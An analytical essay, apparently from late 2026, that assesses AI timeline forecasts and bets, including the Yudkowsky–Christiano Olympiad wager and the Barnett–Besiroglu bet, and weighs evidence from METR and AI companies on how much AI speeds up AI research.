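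Since both views predict modest use in 2026, the Census and Gallup figures barely help to decide between them. Sceptics can fairly say that adoption matches their forecasts, but not that this makes an early automated coder unlikely. They would have a stronger case if AI companies themselves were slow to rely on AI. Narayanan agreed with Cotra that seeing those companies hand over broad authority to AI would substantially change his views. METR's November estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed doesn't show whether they have done so, because an AI can speed up a great deal of research without deciding what the company buys or who leads a team.

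### Patel and learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI can't yet learn on the job as a new employee does. Over six months, an employee becomes useful by picking up context, noticing their own failures and improving, whereas today's models don't keep what they learn from one task to the next. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025), Patel based two forecasts on this, each at even odds. The first was that by 2028 AI would be able to do his small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts and invoices, as well as a competent manager could in a week. The second was that by 2032 it would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does.

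Neither forecast is due, but Patel had already moved slightly towards longer timelines in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. His reason was that AI companies were putting so much effort into demonstrations and practice environments for particular skills, which an AI that learned as people do wouldn't need. His clearest example is robotics. A person can learn to operate today's robots by remote control with very little training, so the hardware must be good enough, but developers still have to visit a thousand homes to collect data on picking up dishes and folding laundry.

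People with short timelines expected this effort too, though they see it as the way to teach AI general skills rather than as a sign that AI can't learn them. The spending is therefore weak evidence about who is right, and Patel was sensible to change his view only slightly. A better test would be whether the next skill takes fewer examples to teach than the last.

*Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (Ren and Khoja, 2025) gives an 80% chance that by the end of 2028 AI will be able to learn from mistakes and written feedback over several weeks, and generally not repeat the mistakes. Patel's 2032 forecast sets a higher standard, so the two aren't directly comparable. If Patel gave a probability for Ren and Khoja's question, the two views could be properly tested against each other.

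Games offer some early evidence. Cotra follows them because they show whether an AI improves over hours of play. In June 2026 Claude Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, close to the time a typical ten-year-old would need. This shows a model can make progress over a long task. To test Patel's claim, you would also have to check whether finishing one game made the model better at the next.

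### A bear case and what would refute it

Thane Ruthenis, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, argued in *A Bear Case* (March 2025) that no known way of improving language models would lead to AGI. Ruthenis believed that the models solve problems close to those in their training data and seem more general than they are because people don't know what that data contains. Ruthenis expected reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to help only where a computer can easily check the answer. Ruthenis also expected models to lose track of long projects as the context they had to maintain became more complicated.

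Ruthenis was about 80% confident of this and expected language models to be useful tools in the 2030s, but not engineers that could do ten people's work unsupervised. Ruthenis expected AGI to come from some other approach, perhaps in 5 to 15 years. The one exception was that if AI "solved" mathematics, which Ruthenis didn't expect, that might invalidate everything else in the post.

Ruthenis thought that AI would probably master FrontierMath by the end of 2025 but doubted that the test meant much, so the argument did not depend on low expectations for benchmarks. The forecast was too optimistic, since the best score by then was 41%.

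When readers asked what would change the forecast, Ruthenis listed six things.

| Evidence that would change Ruthenis's mind | Situation in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A model plays games like *Pokémon* well without training for them | Largely met |
| A model does well on the "Millennium Prize Benchmark" | A Millennium Prize problem, the Riemann hypothesis, has fallen to Claude with human guidance |
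| Agents build a huge codebase for a novel problem without help, or AI "solves" software engineering | Partly met: the codebases exist, but the problems were not novel |
| Competent people start taking direction from AI on business and research | No agreed measure |
| AI becomes useful for generating hypotheses in Ruthenis's own research | Only Ruthenis can judge |
| Reasoning models generalise in ways that look scary to Ruthenis | Only Ruthenis can judge |

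One reader objected that anything that passed these tests would already be AGI. Ruthenis called the complaint valid, but said the list was only meant to show that the view could be proved wrong, and that the evidence that changed it would probably be something nobody had thought of yet. Another reader defended the tests by pointing out that Hofstadter had made the same mistake about chess.

That defence has held up well. In under two years, AI has wholly or partly passed the three tests that outsiders can check, but it still can't plan a wedding. Either the tests were poor signs of general intelligence, or Ruthenis's doubts need major revision.

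The details partly support both. Ruthenis regarded *Pokémon* as an easy version of the game test, because the internet is full of guides to it, and preferred games released after a model's training data ends. *Slay the Spire 2*, a newer card game, comes closer to meeting that criterion. Planned Obsolescence reported in August that agents with software tailored to the game won 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels higher.

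AI can do far more in software than Ruthenis expected, but mostly on the kinds of tasks where Ruthenis expected it to do best. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time on programming jobs that take people years or even decades, provided that the result is easy to check and the job needs no new ideas. For 90% reliability, it predicted only hours or days. The 50% forecast is very hard to reconcile with the claim that software agents break down once a codebase becomes complex, but it is limited to easily checked jobs that need no new ideas, a condition Ruthenis had stressed.

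The tests that depend on personal experience will probably never settle anything. In the comments on *A Bear Case*, a researcher described using Claude 4 to turn a rough intuition into a proof, with OpenAI's o3-pro sometimes supplying the right insight. Ruthenis replied that when this happens, the person has usually done 90% of the work by setting up the problem. Programmers disagree too. In the comments on *AI #149*, one saw "basically no change since August" in AI's coding, while another, who worked on a million lines of code, found Claude Opus 4.5 quite a step up.

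In that discussion, Ruthenis and Daniel Kokotajlo agreed that the key question was whether AI was getting better at pursuing long projects of any kind. Kokotajlo thought it was, and that it would probably be able to replace a really good engineer at an AI company within a few years. Ruthenis expected each increase in the length of project AI could handle to require steeply more computing power. A third participant, who was also sceptical, distinguished two kinds of long project. Some can be handed from one capable person to another at any moment with a short briefing, and AI may well learn to do those. Others depend on knowledge that takes months to acquire. If AI improves at the first kind but stalls at the second, a rising average will hide the weakness that sceptics care about, whereas separate scores would show it.

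### Rival forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think a good team with simple computer tools already forecasts nearly as accurately as the available information allows, unlike in chess, where huge amounts of calculation give a machine an overwhelming advantage.

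In their December 2025 list of predictions, Ren and Khoja disagreed with them about forecasting. Two of those predictions have now come due.

In the first forecast, Ren and Khoja gave an 85% chance that a leading model would score above 90% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2026. Anthropic reported about 94% for Claude Mythos Preview in April, so the forecast came true months early. This doesn't undermine the position of Narayanan and Kapoor, who had never denied that benchmark scores would rise. If they would have given the forecast an 80% chance, its success favours Ren and Khoja by a ratio of only 85 to 80. The same applies to the forecast that by March 2027 AI would succeed on at least half of software tasks that take people eight hours or more. Ren and Khoja gave this a 90% chance, and Mythos Preview met the threshold almost a year early, according to METR's measurement.

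The second was a real challenge to the sceptics. Ren and Khoja gave a 60% chance that AI would meaningfully outperform most trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events by the end of November 2026. They say Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted this would not happen for at least a decade. If we put the sceptics' probability at 5%, a "yes" would favour Ren and Khoja by 12 to 1, and a "no" would favour the sceptics by 95 to 40.

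Nobody seems to have ruled on the question by early December. Ren and Khoja would accept a lower average squared error than Metaculus or Polymarket on a representative set of questions, but they named neither the set nor a judge. The two sides' predictions also aren't quite opposites, because an AI could beat most trained individuals and still lose to the teams with computer tools that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. Beating the large forecasting platforms, which combine many people's judgements, would be much stronger evidence against their prediction. Until someone settles this, it would be wrong to score the question as a "no" just because the deadline has passed.

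The persuasion forecast has fared worse. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving to charity isn't against a donor's interests. That is a reasonable reading of their words, but a sceptic who thought humans were already about as persuasive as anything could be should not have expected AI to do nearly three times as well as professionals.

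The best test on Ren and Khoja's list is two years away. They give a 65% chance that by the end of 2028 AI will be running a successful business with at least ten human employees and revenue above $10 million a year, in an industry built on long-term relationships. Narayanan told Cotra he wasn't sure the ability to run a successful company made sense as a fixed skill, since success means having an edge over rivals who would use the same AI. He expected companies to hand business decisions over to AI gradually, over decades. A single such firm by 2028 would be much more surprising on his view than on theirs, though it wouldn't refute his view.

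### When a revision is fair

People should revise forecasts as they learn more, so a change of position isn't suspicious in itself. It matters whether the change came before or after the result it explains, and whether later results could still prove the new position wrong.

Ruthenis passes the first check. Later in 2025, *4 Scenarios & 2 Modifiers* withdrew most of the exception about mathematics. Ruthenis now thought language models could more or less automate formal proof without being AGI. They can keep far more in view than a person can and know countless obscure theorems, so they may not need the new concepts a human would have to invent. Ruthenis made this revision before AI proved any of 2026's famous results, which fit the revised view much better than the original one.

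The second check is harder to pass because the revised view says that AI can't innovate, but Ruthenis admits to having no precise definition of innovation. It is therefore unclear whether Dana Moshkovitz's remark that the Unique Games proof uses a completely new construction counts against the view. In *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, Ruthenis adds that even a random generator would find any proof eventually, so what matters is whether AI finds one efficiently. This could be tested if Ruthenis named an amount of money or computing power below which producing a new idea would count as innovation.

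The revised post also broadens its 80% forecast. At first, the 80% covers only the scenario in which language models can't automate their own improvement. In the summary, it also covers scenarios in which they can, but the results are disappointing. Most people would treat AI that automates AI research as strong evidence against the bear case, but the forecast in the summary could still come true if that happened.

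The same checks give mixed results for people with short timelines. The AI Futures Project's switch from time horizons to coding uplift passes both checks. Its decision to drop SWE-bench from its list of graded predictions was less fair. The stated reason was the benchmark's age, but SWE-bench was already known to be one of the scenario's worst results.

Cotra's record this year is a good model for both sides. In January she published ten predictions about AI's abilities, half of which she thought about 80% likely and half about 20%. Within weeks she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that a separate forecast about software was much too cautious. In August she reviewed all ten predictions and judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. She didn't automatically raise her estimate for an intelligence explosion, partly because she had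 chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which are also easier for AI. Sceptics make much the same argument when AI tops a benchmark, but it is more convincing from Cotra because she was discounting evidence for a possibility she takes seriously.

Narayanan's assistant test expires on 31 December. If nothing has passed it by then, he can fairly count that in his favour, but only slightly if he always thought such an assistant unlikely. If one appears in the spring of 2027, it will miss the window that he and Cotra discussed, but the obstacles will still have been overcome in about two years rather than decades. He should then revise his view nearly as much as he said he would, just as *AI 2027* should get most of the credit if the automated coder it forecasts arrives a few months late.

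## Bets between people who disagree

Ren and Khoja gave their odds on AI forecasting, but Narayanan and Kapoor never accepted their wording or named odds of their own. A bet requires the two sides to agree in advance on what counts as a win, and it shows something about each side's odds, because people don't usually accept bets they expect to lose money on. Agreeing on terms is hard, though, so people bet on the questions where they can settle them, and their views may not depend on those questions at all.

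### Gradual or abrupt progress

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published their unusually thorough search for a bet. Eliezer Yudkowsky has long warned that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, and Paul Christiano is an AI alignment researcher. Christiano expected AI to become more useful in small steps, with the world economy doubling over some four-year period before it ever doubled in a single year. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near 5% a year until some AI crossed a threshold of generality, after which the world would end almost immediately. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates the difference with self-driving cars. Yudkowsky thought AI might destroy the world before the average person could buy one, because selling the cars requires government approval and an AI could destroy the world without it.

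Christiano offered to bet on anything to do with AI, science or technology. He kept seeing events that seemed to favour Yudkowsky's view, and a larger number that seemed to count against it, but he didn't trust himself to judge afterwards what Yudkowsky would have predicted. A bet made in advance would avoid that problem.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding something to bet on. Christiano thought it very likely that the world economy would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe, and Yudkowsky thought this would be hard to achieve. But Yudkowsky could win that bet only when the world ended. They also considered the income from Codex, OpenAI's early coding assistant, which Christiano expected to grow smoothly. Yudkowsky said he should not be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. Their forecasts for machine translation in 2024 turned out to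 be much the same.

It is hard to bet against someone with a broad view of what might happen, because they seldom think any particular surprise is likely. Ajeya Cotra identified this part of the problem in a conversation with Christiano and Yudkowsky. She asked how long an AI working alone would take to improve itself to overwhelming power, with possible answers from two hours to two years. As she understood them, Christiano ruled out two hours and thought two years likely, while Yudkowsky answered "who knows" for the whole range.

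A set of small bets could have avoided this problem. Christiano suggested using five possible surprises that Yudkowsky thought perhaps 20% likely and Christiano thought 5% likely, but they never drew up such a list. If the five were independent and none happened, the results would favour Christiano by (0.95/0.80)⁵, or about 2.4 to 1.

Yudkowsky and Christiano came closest to a forecast that their positions depended on when Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from very little play. He first thought it might clearly disprove Christiano's view as applied to current AI. But an outside estimate put the improvement at about fourfold, and Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought gains of about twofold and fourfold. DeepMind, the leading laboratory in the area, also published similar results almost immediately. Yudkowsky agreed that the episode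 favored Christiano's view.

In that discussion, which Christiano and Yudkowsky also published, Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's view had a "load-bearing assumption" that world-changing AI would come from a mainstream, heavily funded line of research. Christiano said that something like that was definitely load-bearing. He said a big commercial application from a clever insight in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view, and he was willing to bet against one every time. Yudkowsky replied that he couldn't think of a future event that Christiano would have strong opinions about, and that he found it just as hard to think of one for himself.

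### The Olympiad odds

In the comments under the first transcript, Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be at all surprised if AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. Christiano put the chance at about 1%, and at less than 4% by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky's estimate for the later date was at least 16%. Christiano then looked up past problems and medal thresholds, saw that four correct answers out of six are sometimes enough for gold, and raised his estimate to 8%.

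Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, from early 2022, set out the terms and treated Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%. The two staked their credibility rather than money.

On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached the gold-medal standard. According to the company's description, quoted by Willison (2025) in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access. Even this simple bet was worded ambiguously. Yudkowsky had spoken of an AI capable of gold by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant an AI built before that summer's contest. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano called this the largest point of confusion and asked for the stricter reading. The market eventually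 resolved to "yes", and Christiano confirmed it.

The likelihood ratio is 16/8, or 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour. Someone who had trusted the two equally as forecasters of AI in mathematics should now favour Yudkowsky by about 67 to 33. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92/84 in Christiano's favour, and the same person should have favoured him by only about 52 to 48.

The result is much weaker evidence about whether AI progress will be gradual. Christiano warned beforehand that the bet mostly tested an intuition about a field he had never worked in. It had little bearing on whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had been investing in programs that prove theorems. One reader proposed a ratio of 1.05 instead of 2, which would move an undecided observer from 50–50 to about 51–49. Christiano agreed that it would be unreasonable to tell people to use 2,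 since neither of them had thought very carefully about the question.

The winning system also fits rather well with the assumption that Christiano's position depends on. It was a language model from OpenAI, one of the best-funded companies in AI, which said it hadn't used narrow methods designed for the task. A cheap program from an obscure team would have been much better evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

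Christiano also said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. The second revision is hard to reconcile with his warnings about the bet, because it implies that a gold medal was more than twice as likely if takeoff would be abrupt than if it would not.

The first revision is large, but he had thought it very unlikely that he would need to make it. If he gave gold an 8% chance and gold would raise his forecast from 25% to 40%, then no gold should have lowered it only to about 24%. The question's value of information was therefore 0.007 bits, about a thirtieth of what A could expect to learn from the programming test in the earlier example. After the result, one reader of the post admitted to having lost track of what had caused the disagreement.

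### Seven conditions for a bet against short timelines

A post on LessWrong claimed a more than 30% chance that extremely dangerous AI was three to seven years away. In April 2022 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who write about AI forecasting, responded with *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They listed seven events and offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of them would happen, either at even odds for the period up to the start of 2026 or at 3 to 1 in their own favour for the period up to the start of 2030.

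Barnett later went through the list and found fault with almost all of it.

| Event | Barnett's later judgement |
|---|---|
| AI scores over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test | Guessing already scores 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years |
| A company spends 10³⁰ operations, or $1 billion of computing, on training one model | Existing trends would easily get there in time |
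| AI scores over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems need no sophisticated intuition |
| AI solves over 80% of the hardest APPS programming problems at the first attempt | Incorrect programs could pass the tests |
| AI wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, on Christiano's criteria | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty |
| A robot washes dishes and puts them away reliably, at close to human speed | Probably a sound prediction |
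| Tesla's self-driving system makes less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Many people drive further than that in a lifetime, so the standard was too low |

Tomás B. accepted the 2026 version, betting $500 against $500, and Nathan Helm-Burger accepted the 2030 version, betting $1,500 against $500. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December, long before either deadline. When Barnett conceded, it wasn't clear that any of the events had happened. GPT-4 had just done very well on MMLU overall, but he didn't know whether it had passed in every subject. He expected to lose anyway, and didn't look forward to years of people declaring victory early.

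The criteria were careful, specifying the dishwashing robot's error rate, its maximum time and whom to email in a dispute, but the bettors hadn't looked closely enough at what the tests contained. In June 2022, after a Google model did unexpectedly well on MATH, Barnett downloaded the problems and found that a computer algebra program could solve some of them. He lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030, but moved his median date for AGI earlier by only a few years.

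Barnett's timelines didn't depend much on the events in the bet, because he saw a huge gap between AI doing well on benchmarks and AI having a large effect on the economy. By the time he conceded, his median date for AI radically transforming the human condition had moved from about 2070 to 2047 over two years. A reader thought that losing the bet should have moved it further, to 2025–2029, the range in the original post. Barnett disagreed because regulation, war and other setbacks could still cause long delays, and he said his basic model hadn't changed.

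Short timelines did not depend on the list either. The original post's author thought only the MMLU and APPS results were likely in the future the post described. Other readers pointed out that an AI could be extremely dangerous without being able to wash dishes or drive. If Barnett and Besiroglu had won, people with short timelines could have kept most of their view. Barnett said they had chosen benchmarks because these were fairly neutral between rival views of how AI would take off. That neutrality made the terms easier to accept but the result less useful for deciding between those views.

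At odds of 3 to 1, Barnett and Besiroglu needed only a 25% chance of being right to break even, and Barnett said when they made the bet that he would probably lose the 2030 version. Anyone taking the other side had to be at least 75% sure that two of the events would happen. Someone who accepted the original post's 30% chance of dangerous AI might reasonably have declined. The small number of takers is therefore weak evidence that people with short timelines didn't believe what they said, though one commenter suspected they didn't.

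### Wagers still open in late 2026

In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) staked $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, judges exchange typed messages with a computer and with people and try to tell which is which. The inventor Ray Kurzweil says a computer will pass by then, and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor says none will. The loser's money goes to a charity linked to the winner's side. Kurzweil (2002) explains in *A wager on the Turing test* that this was meant to be the first long-term bet run by the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking.

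Forecasters lean towards Kurzweil. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave him an 85% chance on Barnett's question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020). Three months earlier, traders in the market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* gave him only 60%. That market pays out only if the Long Now Foundation announces that he has won, so its price also reflects doubts about how the test will be run.

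Those doubts are reasonable. Commenters on another market, *AGI When?*, pointed out that companies train their models to be honest, so a model might refuse to pass itself off as human. It might also reveal itself by being obviously smarter than a person. Kapor would then win under the terms of the bet, even though AI would have gone well beyond what he doubted it could do. The bet is also a poor guide to larger questions, and FRI's superforecasters expected to learn almost nothing from it about the risk of extinction.

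Gary Marcus has a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, that has a little over a year left. In December 2024 they listed ten tasks and agreed that Brundage would win if AI could do eight of them by the end of 2027. Four are things ordinary adults might do, such as following the plot of a new film or learning a new video game. Two need professional skill: writing persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The last four are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and translating mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

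Even if AI does the six easier tasks, Brundage needs two of the last four to win. Translating proofs looks the most achievable, although the revised terms require success on all 20 papers. For the discovery task, the judges would have to decide how much human help is allowed, a question that has already come up with this year's mathematical results. They must also judge whether a task is feasible at modest cost, even if nobody has tried it. Marcus and Brundage must agree on the judges and have given them broad discretion.

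This bet has an advantage over the others because both men agreed beforehand that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence, so Marcus could not easily dismiss such a result. A failure would count heavily against Brundage, who staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000. In an ordinary bet at those odds, Brundage would need to be about 91% sure of winning. Marcus would need only a 9% chance, which is why a note on the terms cautions against inferring his beliefs from the odds. But both have promised to give away their stakes whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity.

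### Money, stakes and judges

Bets work badly for people who expect upheaval, because they would collect their winnings when money might be worth little to them. Helm-Burger put up $1,500 to gain $500 nearly eight years later. Even if he were certain to win, he would earn less than 4% a year. One of Barnett and Besiroglu's readers pointed out that an index fund should do better.

The sceptic can solve part of this problem by paying first. Commenters on Barnett and Besiroglu's offer mentioned a bet that works this way. The economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky in advance, and Yudkowsky must repay him with winnings if the world hasn't ended by 2030. This is in effect a loan, so it benefits the pessimist only if a bank would charge more interest. The sceptic must also trust the pessimist to keep enough money to repay it. Besiroglu proposed a series of two-year contracts instead, so neither side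 would have to wait until the end to be paid.

Most stakes are too small to show how strongly someone believes something. In *A bet for Samo Burja*, the writer offers $1,000 against $100 that AGI will arrive within five years, and apologises for not offering more. The writer had left a well-paid job in machine learning three years earlier to work on AI safety, and the lost salary is better evidence of conviction than the $1,000. Large offers may go unanswered. When Marcus challenged Elon Musk to a bet about AGI in 2022, other experts helped raise the stake to $500,000, according to Marcus and Wadhwa (2022), but Musk didn't reply. He could have had many reasons, so his silence is weak evidence of what he believed.

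Disputes over the result are easier to prevent. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* names Zvi Mowshowitz to settle the result if the two sides can't agree. A referee might have caught the confusion over Christiano's deadline, but would not have helped Barnett, whose tests were easier than he thought.

The same post raises the question of how winning such a bet could change people's minds. Christiano publishes his expected revisions along with his odds, which is a good start. If Barnett had written in April 2022 that losing would move his median by only a few years, people with short timelines could have asked for a different list before anyone put up money.

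## Measuring whether AI speeds up AI research

Barnett and Besiroglu's list would have been better if it had included how much AI speeds up AI research, because the answer could count against either side. The events in the second half of *AI 2027* can't happen unless AI greatly accelerates its own development. The forecasts of people who expect bottlenecks, as in the Amdahl's law model from the Georgetown workshop, depend on that acceleration staying limited.

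Both sides can accept that AI makes programming much faster. They disagree more about how much it speeds up research as a whole, and most about how fast the resulting models improve.

| | If AI sets off an early explosion | If the gains level off |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of coding | Rises many times over | Rises many times over |
| Speed of research | Follows, as AI takes over experiments and then ideas | Rises until experiments or human judgement set the pace |
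| Pace at which models improve | Doubles, then keeps rising | Rises by a limited amount, then steadies |

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the last of these numbers to show how far apart they can be. Suppose models are improving twice as fast as before. They improve because companies use more computing power and researchers find better algorithms, but AI researchers' extra speed helps only with the algorithms. If algorithms account for half of the progress, they must be improving three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

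Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that their work and their experiments matter equally:

pace of algorithmic progress = √(researchers' speed × computing power for experiments),

with each quantity measured relative to its earlier trend. If computing power stays on trend, researchers must work nine times as fast to triple the pace, or four times as fast to double it. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises her estimate to about ten. She compares this to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside, which is worth more than hiring ten times as many people. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so coding itself would probably have to speed up even more. A company can therefore report a spectacular coding uplift while its models improve only slightly faster than before.

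### Trials with programmers

A randomised trial is the most direct way to find out how long the same work would have taken without AI. In early 2025 METR had 16 experienced open-source programmers do 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. AI tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' mistaken belief is still a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much AI speeds them up.

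When METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025, it recruited 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero change.

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30–50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One never finished any of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Another compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people more selective.

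For example, suppose AI halves the time for half of a programmer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest, so the true saving is 25%. If the programmer holds back half of the tasks that AI helps with, the trial will find a saving of only 17%. METR therefore thinks its estimate is probably too low. The first trial showed that people can value AI without being any faster, so their refusal to work without it doesn't prove that it speeds them up.

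METR is considering shorter experiments with better pay, and trials in which each person uses AI for every task or for none. The second design would stop people from keeping particular tasks out of the study, but would make recruitment even harder. Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure only coding speed, and on open-source projects rather than inside an AI company.

### What employees say, and what they produce

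Anthropic's employees have reported ever larger gains. An earlier system card (a company's technical report on a model), quoted in *wunan's shortform*, gave a median uplift of 2× for heavy users and a mean above 3×. By April 2026 the average was 4×. In October, users of the best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, double what they had said a few months earlier about Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

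The October figure came from informal Slack polls. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR called them very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and individual gains don't add up to an equal gain for the company. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos in the spring, gave an outside estimate of about 1.6× for the speed-up of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic, much lower than the employees' own estimates.

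People can overstate their uplift even if they time themselves accurately. In its survey, METR (2026) distinguishes gains in speed from gains in value. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a chart in one hour that would have taken 20 hours by hand, and that they would never have thought worth making without AI. The gain in speed is 20-fold, but the chart may be worth less than an ordinary hour's work.

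Counting output avoids relying on people's impressions. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that researchers' effective output must have more than doubled, because they would have had little use for that much more code if other work strictly limited their research. In a formula like Cotra's, if coding counts for half of the work, eight times as much code multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8.

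Kwa's argument assumes that each line of code is as useful and as concise as before 2025, but AI can easily write more code than a job needs. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion. One reader replied to Kwa that they were testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

### What agents finish at OpenAI

OpenAI examined the research tasks that its staff had given to AI agents. It estimates that between March and October, the share that agents completed unaided rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

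These real tasks are more relevant than a benchmark, but nobody held the mix of tasks constant. The rise overstates how much the agents improved if researchers learned which jobs suit agents and handed over more of those, and understates the improvement if researchers started giving agents harder tasks. Rerunning a fixed sample of March's tasks with October's agents would show how much of the rise came from better models.

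OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount in one question and 30% of its computing power in another. These questions come close to testing directly for the automated coder, which is defined by what a company would give up to keep it.

The answers also allow a rough check on claims of enormous uplift. Someone willing to lose at most 40% of the team to keep agents must think that the other 60% with agents would achieve as much as the whole team without agents, which implies an uplift of about 1.7 (1/0.6). Someone who believed in a 12-fold uplift should be willing to lose up to 92% of the team. OpenAI's agents may be less useful than Anthropic's, and people may have imagined falling back on older tools or worried about losing colleagues' judgement, but these reasons would have to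 explain a roughly sevenfold difference.

ixbt.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers still credited people with most of the main ideas behind the company's latest models. Some who work on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, had developed ideas with the company's coding agent, and one said it had suggested important ones. The article also reports that OpenAI's researchers each ran 5.7 eight-hour "workdays" of agent time per day, 11 times as much as before. The best models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024.

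That is only about 17% faster. Someone who expects bottlenecks would predict a gain this small from a huge increase in activity, though much of the increase was recent and may not yet have affected finished models.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The strongest evidence of a large speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied test scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency, computing power, headcount, code output and staff surveys. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic withheld a small amount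 of information it considered too sensitive.

The main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. From all the evidence it had seen, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

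METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but Rodriguez explains that METR thought these couldn't account for how long it had lasted. METR's best guess was that AI's help caused about 80% of the current acceleration. On that estimate, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, instead of 2 times. AI therefore multiplies its pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7, as Lifland and colleagues calculated.

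AI mostly assisted people rather than doing research alone. By August, Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's report is about 100 pages long, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other companies a roadmap. METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full publication might not have settled the matter.

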